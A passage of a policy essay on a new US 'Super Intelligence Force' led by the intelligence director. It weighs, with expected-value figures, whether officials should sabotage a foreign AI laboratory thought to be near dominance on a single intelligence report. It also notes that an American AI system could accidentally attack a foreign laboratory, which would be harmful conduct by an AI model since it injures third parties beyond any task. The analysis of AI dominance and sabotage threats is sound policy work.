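On 4 October 2026 Trump named the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Trump said its purpose is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Clayton had already rejected calls for a pause in AI development, arguing that other countries would carry on and telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI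 and on the government's role, so its report is due in early February 2027 if that period began with the announcement. It answers to the president and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

As director, Clayton is also the president's principal intelligence adviser, and the council that would write an estimate on Chinese AI works for him. He would be telling the president how close China was while running the effort to stay ahead of it. This conflict of interest could bias him either way, because a report that a Chinese laboratory was about to overtake the Americans would support his case for moving fast, and a report that it was far behind would suggest that he was succeeding. He may handle the conflict scrupulously, but an analyst who thought he hadn't would have to complain to an ombuds who works under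 one of his deputies.

There are arguments for the appointment. The force deals largely with domestic matters, such as relations with companies, consumers and religious groups, and no public information about it mentions sabotage. Its charter includes a review of how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, which could help officials find out sooner that an American system has accidentally attacked a foreign laboratory. Regular contact with American companies would also help the intelligence agencies learn what normal AI research looks like.

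Clayton could keep these benefits and still let someone else judge foreign projects. The chairman of the National Intelligence Council could approve the standing estimate in his place, and dissenting agencies could brief the president directly. Neither change needs a new law, but both would depend on the goodwill of the people they were meant to check.

### The cost of waiting

The officials who wanted to act within ten days have a serious argument. If the report is true, the laboratory's systems may be improving every day. A government that spends three weeks looking for a second source could lose its access to the network or find that sabotage no longer works.

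Extending the earlier example shows when the officials are right. Suppose a real bid for dominance would do 1,000 units of harm, sabotage works half the time, and an attack does 10 units of harm, plus another 30 if the project is harmless. Attacking on the single report then gains about 130 on average. Waiting for an independent second source, and attacking only if it agrees, gains about 139, even though that source would wrongly clear one dangerous project in ten. A 6 per cent chance of being too late would wipe out this advantage, so on these figures the attack should probably go ahead without waiting.

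The figures leave out retaliation. If any attack has a one in five chance of starting a war as bad as the danger itself, attacking on one report loses about 70 on average, while waiting gains about 68. Waiting is then better than doing nothing unless the chance of being too late is close to one half. The case for attacking without waiting therefore depends heavily on the belief that the victim will not find out who attacked or will not retaliate. Officials should have to defend that belief as carefully as the report about the laboratory, and a second source on the laboratory would not help them judge it.

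While reviewers looked for the engineer, planners could prepare the attack, seek the finding and brief the committees, so that only the final order depended on the answer. But an operation is harder to call off once aircraft are in the air or code is inside a network, and a victim who discovered the code would not assume that it was a precaution. Analysts also have to answer when an answer is due, and a request for another month might not be acceptable. Under ICD 203, they must not avoid a difficult judgment merely to reduce the risk of being wrong. On the ninth day they could answer that the laboratory is unlikely to be near the threshold, and add in a separate sentence that they have low confidence in this judgment.

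These checks weaken deterrence to some extent, as supporters of MAIM could argue, because a rival who knows that Washington needs proof will count on finishing before Washington has it. But deterrence also requires that those who comply are not attacked. If American agencies reviewed a harmless laboratory every month and attacked at every alarm, the error rates used earlier would give it a 72 per cent chance of being attacked within a year, however carefully it kept to the rules. Its owners would gain very little by holding back, and might reasonably decide to finish the dangerous project before an attack came.
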